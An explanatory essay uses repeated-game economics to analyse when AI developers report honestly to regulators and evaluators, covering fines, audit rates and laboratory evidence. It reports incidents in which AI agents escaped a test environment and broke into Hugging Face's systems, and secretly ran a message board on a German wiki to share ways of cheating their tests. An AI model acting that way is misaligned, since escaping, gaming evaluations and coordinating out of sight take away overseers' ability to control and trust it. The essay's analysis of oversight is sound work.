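# When repeated dealings between AI developers and overseers can replace verification, and when they fail

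## Why might an overseer rely on trust instead of checking?

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, know far more about those models than outsiders do. An overseer is any outside body that relies on a developer's reports: a regulator, a government testing body, or an evaluator (a non-government organisation that assesses a company and reports on it). Overseers often cannot check what developers tell them, but they may still have grounds to believe it, because the two sides will deal with each other again and a developer that hides something today may face consequences later. Economists have long analysed such arrangements, mostly among traders, lenders and firms.

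Two developers' dealings with the US government illustrate the problem. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the government, which mentioned the discoveries in its own announcement on December 2. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

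Before each company told anyone, only a handful of researchers knew of a worrying result in a model that the public had never seen. Telling the government would invite scrutiny and perhaps a delay, while staying silent would leave the release plan intact, at least for a while. Both companies told the government, but an outside overseer could not have known that there was anything to tell. The public still cannot check whether they did so "promptly", because the companies keep the relevant dates to themselves. There is an obvious reason to keep the methods secret, since they could help an attacker, but this secrecy prevents checking as much as unjustified secrecy would.

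### What stands in the way of checking

Verification means establishing that a report is true from evidence that does not depend on the reporter's good faith, which is a demanding standard for AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading companies, defines such verification as resting on "deep, secure access to non-public information", which developers have reasons to refuse. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists the main reasons as trade secrets and the privacy of people whose data the company holds. Even someone who can only question a model and read its answers may be able to extract training data or train a rival model on the outputs.

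The access that companies guard most closely can also matter most. In one of their experiments, Goyal et al. used a small neural network as the auditor.

A network had to detect when a developer had passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. How well it did depended on access to the model's internal layers. But more queries and computing power helped more than deeper access in measuring whether a model treats two groups equally.

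Outside investigators can have very limited access to an AI developer, even after a serious incident. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, software that acts on its own over many steps, escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

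Expertise is scarce too, and most experts work at AI companies. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) quoted AI companies and safety officials who describe the research community as small and close-knit. An Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. An overseer that wants people who can judge a frontier model will often have to hire them from the developers.

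Even with enough money and access, an overseer would still struggle to check some of the most important risks, because there is no agreed way to measure them. For example, nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers companies' claims on the subject too imprecise to verify.

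### The one-shot reporting game

Suppose a developer has found something worrying, the overseer has no way to check, and the two will never deal with each other again. The developer either discloses the finding or conceals it. The overseer doesn't know whether the developer's reports are complete. It can rely on them, acting on whatever they contain and otherwise leaving the developer alone, or it can ignore them and impose blanket precautions. In each cell below, the first number is the developer's payoff and the second is the overseer's.

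| | Overseer relies on reports | Overseer imposes its own precautions |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer discloses** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Developer conceals** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers come from *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013), which uses them for a firm that chooses how much effort to put in and a customer who chooses what to buy. The argument depends only on how the numbers rank.

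If the overseer relies on the developer's reports, the developer gets 3 from concealing an unwelcome finding and 2 from disclosing it. If the overseer imposes precautions, the developer gets 1 from concealing and 0 from disclosing. Either way, the developer gains 1 now by concealing the finding. This is the concealment gain, g.

Let p be the probability the overseer assigns to disclosure. Relying on reports gives the overseer 3p on average, while precautions give it 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Relying is better only if p is at least one half. The overseer can work out that a developer with these payoffs always conceals, so p is zero and the overseer imposes precautions. Both sides end with 1, although honest reports and reliance would have given the developer 2 and the overseer 3.

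The developer would therefore gain if it could commit to disclosing, which is one reason a developer might welcome an inspector. If checks exposed every concealment and the penalty were larger than 1, the developer would do better to disclose even in a single encounter.

*The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral, 2005) describes the same problem between a seller and a buyer. The seller can make a working product with effort e, where e is between 0 and 1, and a working product is worth 1 to the buyer. The buyer cannot tell before paying whether the product works. Once paid, the seller gains nothing from the effort and so doesn't make it. A buyer who foresees this offers nothing, and a trade that would have created 1 − e in value never happens. Cabral's buyer learns after the purchase whether the product works, but an overseer may never learn whether a report was complete.

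Real developers employ people with consciences, and some developers would disclose at a loss. For such a developer, g may be zero or negative once its payoffs include what it cares about. But the overseer cannot tell which kind of developer it is facing.

### Promises that no court enforces

The argument for concealment assumes that the developer and overseer will have no future dealings. In a repeated game, the same parties face the same kind of choice many times and can react to what happened before. An overseer can rely on a developer's reports until it learns that the developer has concealed something. The developer then has to weigh what it gains from concealment now against what it would lose later if the overseer found out.

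Economists usually credit this line of thought to Macaulay (1963), *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, which contains no game theory. Macaulay drew on interviews with 68 business people and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, and nearly all of the companies had plants in Wisconsin. He found that manufacturers made surprisingly little use of contract law. A large packaging company checked samples of its orders from 1953 to 1956 and found that 60% to 75% of them, depending on the year, had produced no agreement on terms or no binding contract. All ten purchasing agents he asked about cancelling orders expected to be able to do so freely, paying at most for the seller's major expenses, whatever the law allowed. None of the purchasing agents or sales managers he asked about disputes had been through a contract trial. One purchasing agent explained that you don't recite clauses at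 the other side "if you ever want to do business again".

Macaulay found that pressures other than the law led sellers to keep their agreements. Sellers wanted repeat orders. Some buyers sent report cards to their suppliers' top management. Purchasing agents gossiped about bad suppliers at trade meetings, so a firm that cheated one customer could lose several. Klein (2013), in *ContractsProf Blog Symposium on Stuart Macaulay*, writes that economists and management scholars know Macaulay's article as the foundation of modern work on relational contracting.

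A relational contract is an understanding that no court could enforce and that holds because each side values the future relationship. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) defines the term in much the same way and finds such agreements both within and between firms. A relational contract is self-enforcing when each side prefers keeping it to facing the consequences of breaking it. Gibbons and Henderson (2016) add that each side must believe the other will keep the promise (credibility) and both must understand what the promise is (clarity).

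Macaulay's findings can't be applied directly to AI. His sample was small and leaned towards machinery makers, and he warned that the bias might be considerable. More important, his manufacturers could manage without lawyers partly because a buyer can usually test whether a product is what he ordered. He wrote that firms tend to want formal contracts when performance is complex and takes a long time, or when a default could do great injury. He expected airlines, for example, to insist on enforceable obligations from aircraft makers. Car dealers also sued manufacturers who had cancelled their franchises, since they no longer had a relationship to protect. Frontier AI resembles these exceptions at least as much as it resembles an order for machine parts.

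### Reputation is a belief about type

Cabral separates two mechanisms that people often combine when they say that a firm with a relational contract is protecting its reputation. The first, which he calls trust, is the expectation that someone will do something. It rests on repetition and the threat of punishment, as a relational contract does. The second is reputation in the strict sense, the overseer's belief about what kind of developer it faces, which it revises with each observation.

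A relational contract does not by itself make past behaviour evidence of future behaviour. Mailath and Samuelson point out that in the standard repeated game, a firm may have made a high effort a hundred times without giving customers any reason to think it more likely to do so now than at the start. This changes if customers think there is even a small chance that the firm is of a type that always makes a high effort. Each good outcome can then raise their estimate of that chance, which gives an ordinary, calculating firm a motive to behave like the reliable type.

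An overseer might rely on a developer because concealment would jeopardize the developer's future dealings, or because it thinks the managers are honest. If it learns that the developer will leave the business next year, the first reason weakens but the second is little changed. If it instead obtains a memo in which the managers consider hiding a finding and conclude that doing so would not benefit them, it can be more confident in their incentives but has reason to doubt their honesty. Most real relationships involve both reasons, and an overseer may not know which one it is relying on.

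### Finding out afterwards

Under a relational contract, an overseer can punish a developer only for concealment that comes to light, and can change its beliefs about the developer only in response to something it observes. Checking in advance means examining the evidence before relying on a report, early enough to prevent harm. Concealment can also be discovered afterwards by any route, including a leak, a journalist or an accident, even if no inspector is involved.

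The German wiki incident of 2026 was one such discovery. For about two months, OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German website as a message board, where they shared tips on cheating on the tests OpenAI was running on them. Two outside researchers found 15,000 edits by searching the open web (Stan, 2026, *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*). OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

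The agents left their traces on a public website, where anyone could come across them, but researchers who find a mathematical weakness with an unreleased model leave no such trail. The chance of discovery therefore depends heavily on what there is to hide, and a high chance for one kind of finding is weak evidence of a high chance for another. A developer can still lose its standing with an overseer when discovery comes late, but late discovery cannot undo harm that has already happened.

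The same incident raised the problem of unclear disclosure rules. OpenAI argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing unintended model behaviour. It had signed an EU code of practice with reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, a wiki full of agents does not clearly fit either category. No US law required disclosure. On September 16 the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary set of rules for disclosing such behaviour, together with six reports. Written rules make it easier to tell later whether a developer broke its word, but they do not by themselves impose consequences for doing so.

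### Honest reporting and safe conduct

Honest reporting means that the overseer learns what the developer knows, while safe conduct depends on what the developer then does with its models. A developer can do one without the other. For example, it might describe a dangerous flaw accurately and release the model anyway, or conceal the flaw and quietly repair it.

A developer's accurate reporting does not show that its conduct is sound, as OpenAI's release of its Astra model illustrates. Nolan reported that the company was rolling the model out while disclosing a substantial decline in how much the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out in ordinary language, can reveal about possible misbehaviour. Outsiders learned of a real drawback from the company itself, but the accuracy of the disclosure does not establish whether releasing the model was wise.

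An overseer's response to reported problems affects both how safely developers act and how honestly they report. If every honest report leads to a long delay, the overseer gets safer conduct in the cases it hears about, but developers also gain more by concealing problems, so it may hear about fewer of them. If nothing ever follows from a report, developers can be honest at little risk, but their honesty changes little. As of September 2026, the United States was closer to the second case. Its federal oversight process was voluntary, and a White House official told Curi that companies worried about their models had "every right, reason and ability to throttle" them.

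## When does honest reporting pay the developer?

A developer that expects to deal with an overseer again benefits from reporting honestly if concealment would lose it at least as much in future trust as it would gain today. Only four quantities are needed to make this comparison.

### The honesty condition

Suppose a developer has just found something unwelcome and would gain g now by concealing it. The concealment comes to light, by whatever route, with probability q, the detection probability. The overseer relies on the developer's reports until it learns of a concealment, and never does so again. A period with the overseer's trust is worth v more to the developer than a period without it, and we call v the relationship value.

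The fourth quantity is the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the weight the developer gives the next period relative to this one. It combines the developer's patience with the chance that the relationship continues. A developer that values next period's money at 98% of this period's and sees a 95% chance of still dealing with the same overseer has a δ of 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93.

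Losing v in the next period costs the developer δv in today's terms, losing it in the period after that costs δ²v, and so on. The whole loss is

δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ)

The developer suffers this loss only if the concealment comes to light, so the expected loss is q times as large. Honesty therefore pays if

g ≤ qδv/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives the same condition as a threshold for patience:

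δ ≥ g/(g + qv)

In the one-shot game, a developer gets 2 if it reports honestly to a trusting overseer and 1 if the overseer distrusts it, so v is 1. The gain from concealment is also 1. If every concealment is discovered, honesty is worthwhile once δ reaches one half. If only half are discovered, δ has to reach two thirds.

The gain from one concealment (g) may well be larger than the value of one period of trust (v), so the next table uses g = 10 and v = 4. Its last column gives the discounted future trust that the developer must stand to lose, measured in periods of v.

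| Detection probability q | Lowest δ at which honesty pays | Periods of trust at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 25 |
| 0 | none | none is enough |

In repeated dealings, a developer that conceals something can lose the overseer's future trust, a penalty that doesn't exist in the one-shot game. But if concealment never comes to light, the developer keeps that trust whatever it does, so it does better by concealing, however patient it is. At δ = 0.9, for example, the overseer's future trust is worth 36 to the developer, and the developer does better by reporting honestly if at least 28% of concealments come to light.

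The threshold at which honest reporting benefits a developer is the same whether it plans to conceal an unwelcome finding once or in every period. Each further concealment adds gain and risk in the same proportion as the first.

But slow discovery weakens the incentive to report honestly. With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, if discovery would end the overseer's trust in the next period, the expected loss is 18, well above the gain of 10. If discovery would end that trust ten periods later, the expected loss falls to about 6, and the developer does better to conceal.

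### Honesty is one possible outcome among many

Meeting the condition makes honesty possible but does not guarantee it. In 1971 the economist James Friedman showed that patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the one-shot equilibrium would. An equilibrium is a set of plans from which neither side can gain by departing alone. The players sustain the outcome by threatening to return to the one-shot equilibrium for good if anyone deviates. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), cites this result among the sources of the folk theorem, which states that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them at least what it could secure for itself.

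Honest reporting met by trust can be an equilibrium, giving the developer 2 and the overseer 3. So can an arrangement much worse for the overseer, in which the developer conceals every second finding and the overseer knows this but relies on the reports anyway. The developer then averages 2.5 and the overseer 1.5. Both do better than the 1 they would each get under permanent distrust, so if both are patient enough, neither gains by breaking the pattern. Permanent distrust, the outcome of the one-shot game, is also an equilibrium.

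The theory can therefore rule out honest reporting when the condition fails, but when the condition holds, it can't predict honest reporting from g, q, v and δ alone. Whether the developer reports honestly then also depends heavily on what each side expects of the other, which is why Gibbons and Henderson stress that both sides need to understand what the promise is.

### What the developer stands to lose

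Even a patient developer that is certain any lie will be discovered has no reason to be honest if the overseer's trust is worth nothing to it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed this for firms that sell goods whose quality buyers cannot judge before they pay. They assumed that managers care only about wealth and that no court enforces promises of quality. They also assumed conditions that favour honesty. Customers know who made each product and tell one another about poor quality at no cost, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all (q = 1 in the terms used above).

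Klein and Leffler found that firms charging the ordinary competitive price would always cheat. Competition pushes the price down to the average cost of making a good product, so an honest firm earns nothing beyond its costs and loses nothing when its customers leave. Customers foresee the cheating and refuse to pay for high quality. Honest firms survive only if customers pay a premium over cost that is large enough to give the firms future profits worth protecting.

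The premium also makes cheating more tempting, because a cheat collects it on every unit and will want to sell more units. But Klein and Leffler showed that, under fairly general cost conditions, a large enough premium makes honesty more profitable than cheating. At an interest rate of 5%, cheating pays only if one period of it earns more than 21 times the profit from an honest period. This is the honesty condition with q equal to 1 and δ equal to 1/1.05.

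They add that the premium has to be higher if customers communicate badly or forget, or if new, uninformed ones keep arriving. In the formula, v matters only through the product qv, so if the chance of discovery falls from 1 to 0.5, the relationship has to become twice as valuable to provide the same incentive. If the chance falls to 0.1, it has to become ten times as valuable.

An overseer's trust can be worth money to an AI developer in several ways, rather than through a single price premium. The overseer may accept the company's own test results instead of repeating the tests, which saves staff time and limits how many outsiders see the company's secrets. It may also clear new models sooner. A company that releases four models a year and gains two weeks on each has eight more weeks of sales in total. Officials who trust a company may give it the benefit of the doubt after an accident,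 or listen to it when they draft rules. Hospitals, banks and government departments that cannot judge a model's safety themselves may follow the overseer's judgment.

Each of these advantages can be small. Faster clearance doesn't help a developer that needs no clearance. Under the voluntary federal process in the United States, for example, a developer that had lost officials' trust could still release its models on schedule. Trust also helps little if the overseer treats all developers alike, whether it approves every model with little scrutiny or gives every model the same long review. And customers who choose a model for its price and abilities may not care what the overseer thinks.

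A developer also has less to lose from dishonest reporting when other companies share the blame. Klein and Leffler note that if buyers can't tell which firm made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales and the guilty firm bears only part of the loss. The same could happen if a scandal at one AI company led to stricter rules for all of them. Its rivals would face the same rules, so the guilty company would be at little competitive disadvantage.

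An overseer can encourage honesty by raising v, but burdens it places on disclosure weaken the incentive. In the earlier example, with g = 10, v = 4 and q = 0.5, honesty requires a δ of 0.83. If the overseer adds a delay that lowers the developer's payoff by 5 whenever the developer discloses a problem, and such disclosures are rare enough to leave v about the same, g rises to 15 and the threshold to 0.88. If the overseer instead imposes an extra burden of 5 per period on developers it has caught concealing something, v rises to 9 and the threshold falls to 0.69. Sometimes the delay after a disclosure is what keeps people safe, and an overseer may have to accept the weaker incentive.

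### The overseer makes promises too

Like the developer, the overseer can be tempted to break a promise, in its case a usually unwritten one to respond to bad news in proportion. Once it has an honest report, it might gain more by making an example of the company to please legislators or the press. A developer that expects this has less reason to disclose.

In *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003), Jonathan Levin studied employers who promise a bonus for good work that no court could measure. The worker can shirk and the employer can refuse to pay, and only the prospect of working together again restrains either of them. Levin showed that their promises are credible only if the two sides' temptations to break them, added together, do not exceed the discounted value of what both would gain by continuing to work together rather than parting. An employer cannot motivate more effort by promising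 a bonus above that limit, because the worker will not believe the promise. In *Relational Contracts* (2023), Macchiavello and Morjaria review more recent empirical tests of such limits.

Suppose δ is 0.9, every breach comes to light, and the relationship is worth 4 per period to the developer and 3 to the overseer. The future of the relationship is then worth 36 to the developer and 27 to the overseer, or 63 in all. If the developer could gain 40 by concealing a finding, and the overseer could gain 10 by turning on a developer that had disclosed one, the two temptations add up to 50, which is within the limit of 63.

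But the developer's temptation of 40 exceeds its own share of 36. In Levin's setting the two sides can pay each other, so an employer with value to spare can pass some of it to the worker. A regulator can't normally pay a company for its candour, but it may be able to offer something else, such as earlier review. If it has nothing suitable to offer, neither side's temptation can exceed that side's own share of the future value, and this relationship fails even though its total value is large enough.

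### When the temptation outgrows the relationship

The calculations above hold g and v constant, but both are likely to change in AI. Reporting a finding that would delay a model costs the developer more as the model's expected sales grow, or when a rival is about to release an equally good model. The benefits the overseer offers in return may grow more slowly.

With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5 as before, and v constant at 4, the expected loss from concealment is 18. If g starts at 10 and grows by 10% each period, it passes 18 after seven periods, and concealment then pays. If v also grows, by 5% a period, the developer has more to lose from the start, and concealment first pays after 27 periods. As long as g grows faster than v, better detection or greater patience can only delay the point at which concealment pays.

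These dates are optimistic about how long honest reporting pays, because they assume that the developer expects to keep the overseer's trust indefinitely. If both sides can foresee when honesty will stop paying, the overseer will plan to stop relying on reports then, which leaves the developer less to lose by misreporting earlier. Trust then breaks down sooner, as it does in any relationship with a known last period.

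There are also reasons to expect v to grow. Getting clearance two weeks sooner is worth more to a company with larger sales, and worth more still if governments make clearance compulsory. Whether g or v grows faster is an empirical question, and the answer could vary by company and by year.

The gain from concealment also varies from one finding to the next. If a developer expects to lose 18 by concealing a problem, it will report problems where concealment would gain it 2, 5 or 10, but hide one where it would gain 50. Its overseer could therefore receive a long run of honest reports about modest problems without learning of the worst one.

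### When an honest developer looks guilty

In the simple version of the model, the overseer never mistakes an honest developer for a dishonest one. In practice, an incident may expose a flaw missing from a developer's report, and the overseer may not be able to tell whether the developer hid the flaw or never noticed it.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied the same problem in cartels, where firms agree to sell less to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others are selling. A drop in price could mean that a rival cheated by selling more, or that customers wanted less. In the model, the firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume the cartel.

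When the arrangement works, no firm cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand. The firms know this but must still fight the price war, because if they did not respond to low prices, any of them could secretly sell more and blame the low prices on weak demand.

An overseer in this position has to withdraw its trust from some developers that have done nothing wrong, because if it always accepted "we didn't know" as an excuse, every developer that concealed something would use it. The length of this punishment therefore matters, which it did not when only guilty developers could suffer it.

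Suppose that g = 10, v = 4 and δ = 0.95. In each period, the overseer sees evidence of concealment with probability 0.5 if the developer has concealed something and 0.05 if it has been honest. An honest developer can expect its first false alarm after about 20 periods. Without false alarms, its relationship with the overseer would be worth 80. If the overseer withdraws its trust for good after the first alarm, the value falls to 41. Honesty is still better for the developer than concealment, but honest developers lose about half the value of the relationship.

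Permanent punishment destroys value unnecessarily here, so the overseer can do better by eventually forgiving the developer. Eleven periods of distrust after each alarm are the fewest that deter concealment, and the relationship is then worth 57 to an honest developer.

False alarms also mean that a developer must be more patient for honesty to be worthwhile. Under permanent punishment with q = 0.5, the threshold for δ rises from 0.83 to 0.88. A developer that may lose the overseer's trust through a false alarm has less to protect, and concealment adds less to the risk it already faces.

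People may not forgive as readily as they should under Green and Porter's theory. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* describes a laboratory test of that theory and a rival one. The results gave Green and Porter's theory some support, but permanent price wars fitted participants' behaviour better than temporary ones. An overseer who behaved the same way would deter concealment but harm honest developers more than necessary.

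### Laboratory evidence

Researchers cannot easily observe a real company's discount factor or its gain from concealment, but they can set both in a laboratory. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, built a small market in which no one could enforce promises. Seven participants acted as firms and ten as workers, although the instructions called them buyers and sellers. In each of 15 periods, a firm offered a wage and asked for a level of effort between 1 and 10. A worker who accepted received the wage regardless of how much effort they then chose to make. Each unit of effort added 10 to the firm's earnings and reduced the worker's.

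In the main version of the experiment, participants kept the same identification number throughout, so a firm could hire the same worker again. Participants formed long relationships without being told to, and firms punished low effort by ending the relationship. Average effort was 6.9, according to a follow-up study of the data, *Competition and Relational Contracts* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2011). About 62% of trades were in relationships that lasted more than one period, and 45% were in relationships of at least six periods.

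The follow-up changed what workers had to lose by putting ten firms and seven workers in the market, so that any worker could find another job. In one version, identification numbers changed at random every period, so nobody could recognise anyone else. Average effort was 6.7 with lasting identities and 4.9 without them. The prospect of dealing with the same person again raised effort substantially, but effort was far above the minimum even without it. Brown and colleagues attribute this to reciprocity, since some workers respond to a generous wage with more effort even when they will gain nothing from it later.

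Relationships were harder to keep when workers had alternatives, which is the effect a smaller v should have. Workers accepted 98% of renewed offers from their current firm when jobs were scarce and 72% when they were plentiful. In about three quarters of the refusals, the worker took an outside offer that paid at least as much. Total effort did not fall, because firms competing for workers paid more and workers reciprocated. An overseer probably couldn't count on this effect, since it doesn't pay wages and a company's board may feel less gratitude than the student participants in Zurich did.

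At the end of every period in the experiment, the firm also learned exactly how much effort its worker had made, so discovery was certain (q = 1). An overseer rarely has that advantage, and we can learn little from the results about honesty when most concealment goes undiscovered.

Dal Bó and Fréchette test the patience threshold more directly, again with every choice visible to the other player. They pooled data from 15 papers, covering 32 combinations of conditions, 2,415 participants and about 157,000 choices. All the experiments used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. After each round the game continued with a fixed probability that the players knew, which served as δ. If the one-round gain from cheating, g, is measured in units of what the players gain each round from cooperating, the threshold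 is g/(1 + g), which is the honesty condition with v and q both equal to 1.

By the seventh game, 14% of participants cooperated in the first round when δ was below the threshold, compared with 49% when it was at or above it. Reaching the threshold clearly matters, but about half of the participants cheated even when cooperation was an equilibrium. The pooled data contradict the common assumption in economics that players will cooperate whenever cooperation can be sustained.

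Participants also had to learn to take the future into account. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that, for one typical set of payoffs, raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increased cooperation by about 13 percentage points in participants' first repeated game, 39 points in their seventh and 61 points in their fifteenth. A participant can complete fifteen repeated games in an afternoon, but a regulator and an AI developer may have only one relationship, and they begin it without that experience.

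Doubt about the other player explains much of the remaining variation. The patience threshold assumes that the other player will cooperate for as long as you do. A player who isn't sure of this also has to consider the loss, l, from cooperating with someone who cheats. If each player thinks there is an even chance that the other will always cheat, cooperating is worthwhile only when δ is at least (g + l)/(1 + g + l).

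In one of the pooled experiments, g was 1, l was 8 and δ was 0.75. This δ was above the basic threshold of 0.5 but below the stricter one of 0.9, and very few participants cooperated. In another, g and l were both one third and δ was 0.875, far above both thresholds, and 86% cooperated. Meeting the stricter threshold increased cooperation on average but did not guarantee it either, and rates were high only where conditions were very favourable.

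A developer faces the same doubt when it does not know whether the overseer will reward honesty. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the overseer will impose precautions whatever it reports, in which case it would lose 10 by disclosing the finding and get nothing in return. With g = 10, v = 4 and certain discovery, the minimum δ at which honesty is worthwhile rises from 0.71 to 0.83. Halving the chance of discovery instead would have the same effect.

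## How much checking does the relationship still need?

If the prospect of future dealings gives a developer too little reason to report honestly, an overseer can add a legal penalty, check some of the reports, or both. Either measure can change what the overseer's trust is worth to the developer, and a badly designed rule can remove as much incentive for honesty as it adds.

### A fine on top of lost trust

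Let F be the fine a developer pays when a concealment comes to light. The developer now risks the fine as well as the overseer's trust, so honesty pays if

g ≤ q(F + δv/(1 − δ))

If g = 10, q = 0.5, δ = 0.8 and v = 4, future trust is worth 16, and a developer that conceals something has an even chance of losing it. Without a fine, the expected loss is 8, less than the gain of 10, so the developer does better by concealing. A fine of 4 raises the expected loss to 10, which is just enough to cancel the gain. If the developer had no relationship to lose, the fine would have to be 20.

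Now suppose the law that introduces the fine also guarantees every developer a fixed timetable for reviews. Developers that officials distrust then wait less time for clearance, so v falls to 3. The expected loss is 0.5 × (4 + 12) = 8, the same as before the law, and honesty fails again. The fine would now have to be 8. For each unit that v falls, the fine must rise by 4 units when δ is 0.8 and by 9 when δ is 0.9. The timetable may still be worth having, since it protects honest developers from an overseer that breaks its own promises, but it weakens the incentive to be honest, which the drafters of the law could easily miss.

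Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, found the same effect in employment. An employer can tie pay to something a court could check, such as the number of units a worker produces, but this sometimes rewards effort that doesn't help the employer. The employer can also promise a bonus for qualities that only a supervisor can judge. If it then refuses to pay, workers stop believing its promises and it has to rely on measured pay alone. The employer therefore loses less by breaking a promise when measured pay alone would work well.

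If the firm would still make a profit without promises, a better court-checkable measure makes its promises less credible. When the measure is nearly perfect, the firm loses so little by cheating that workers believe none of its promises, including those that would have produced the best possible effort. But if the firm would have to close without promises, a better measure makes the relationship more profitable and leaves the punishment for cheating as severe as before, so the firm can credibly promise larger bonuses. A numerical illustration in Baker and colleagues' 1993 working paper rates the measure by the variance of its response to useful effort, with lower variance meaning a better measure. Credible promises were impossible when the variance was below about 0.9. Above about 3.2, pay based on the measure alone was unprofitable, and improving the measure strengthened promises. Their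 evidence from real firms consists of case studies, which fit the model but are not a strong test of it.

In the AI case, the developer is the party tempted to break a promise, but the same comparison applies. A formal rule supports honest reporting if it helps trusted developers more than distrusted ones. If the law in the example had reserved its fast timetable for developers in good standing, v might have risen to 5 and the expected loss to 12.

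Small fines may also weaken any desire managers have to obey the law or cooperate with officials for its own sake. *Certainty of Punishment* cites a substantial literature in which monetary incentives, particularly small ones, crowd out such motives, as well as work by Short and Toffel (2010) in which explicit threats reduced compliance with environmental rules. In the example above, a fine of 4 adds only 2 to the expected loss from concealment. If the fine also led managers to treat disclosure as a commercial decision, and so raised g by more than 2, the overseer would have done better without it.

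*Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000), a survey of research on enforcement, lists other limits on large fines: statutory caps, political resistance to severe penalties that fall on few offenders, and the fact that a firm cannot pay more than it owns. Some US corporations deliberately reduced how much they could be made to pay by moving their most hazardous activities into subsidiaries with few assets.

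### How many reports to check

An overseer can also raise q by checking reports itself. Let q₀ be the chance that a concealment comes to light without the overseer's help. If the overseer checks a randomly chosen share i of reports, and a check always finds what the developer has hidden, then

q = 1 − (1 − q₀)(1 − i)

With g = 10, δ = 0.8 and no fine, the honesty condition requires q to be at least 2.5/v. The table gives the smallest share of reports the overseer must check.

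| Value of trust per period (v) | Half of concealments surface anyway | One in ten surfaces anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 81% |
| 4 | 25% | 58% |
| 8 | none | 24% |

A valuable relationship can therefore replace much of the checking, or all of it if concealments often come to light without checks. If few do, overseers still need to check about one report in four, even when the developer has twice as much to lose as in the earlier example.

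Those shares are for checks that find everything developers hide. If checks find only half of it, every share in the table doubles, and three of the six exceed 100%. In those three cases, even checking everything would not be enough without a fine or a more valuable relationship. This matters for AI because, as Cotra argued, some of the companies' most important claims about risk are too imprecise to verify.

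Companies can also make themselves harder to check. Heyes describes plants that set up "sanitized areas", clean but useless parts of a site that make an inspector less likely to find the illegal outlet. In his model, more frequent inspections and higher penalties both encourage this, sometimes so much that pollution gets worse. More thorough inspections discourage it, because concealment is less worthwhile when inspectors are harder to mislead. He concludes that regulators should inspect less often and more thoroughly than simpler models recommend. For an overseer of AI developers, that would favour a few deep examinations with access to staff and internal records over many questionnaires.

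### Checking offenders more often

An overseer with few inspectors can concentrate them on companies with bad records. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington used this idea to explain why firms complied with US Environmental Protection Agency rules much of the time, even though the agency rarely pursued the violations it saw and the penalties were small compared with the cost of compliance. In his model, the regulator sorts firms into a good group, which it rarely inspects, and a bad group, which it inspects often. A firm caught violating in the good group moves to the bad one, and a firm found complying in the bad group has a chance of returning.

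Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, set out the model and chose these numbers for a laboratory test.

| | Good group | Bad group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Result of an inspection | A violator moves to the bad group | A compliant firm returns with probability 0.9 |

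Suppose compliance costs 200 per period and δ is 0.9. In the bad group the expected fine is 150, so a firm that considered only the present period would violate and save 50. But complying also gives it a 45% chance of returning to the good group. If the firm violates in the good group and complies in the bad one, its expected costs from now on are about 599 in the good group and 877 in the bad group, a difference of 277 before rounding. The chance of returning next period is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.45 × 277, or about 112. This is more than the 50 it would save by violating, so the firm complies even though the expected fine alone is too small to make it do so. Economists call this effect leverage. It disappears if the probability of return after a clean inspection falls from 0.9 to 0.1, because the firm then does best never to comply.

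Once the firm is back in good standing, compliance costs it 200, while a violation costs about 60 (an expected fine of 10 plus about 50 for the risk of demotion). So the firm violates until an inspector catches it, complies until it is released, and then starts violating again. It spends about 69% of its time in the good group, violating throughout, and complies the other 31%. That is still more compliance than the regulator would get by spreading the same inspections evenly. The scheme requires inspections in about 29% of periods. At that rate, even if the regulator always charged the higher fine, the expected penalty would be 88 and the firm would never comply.

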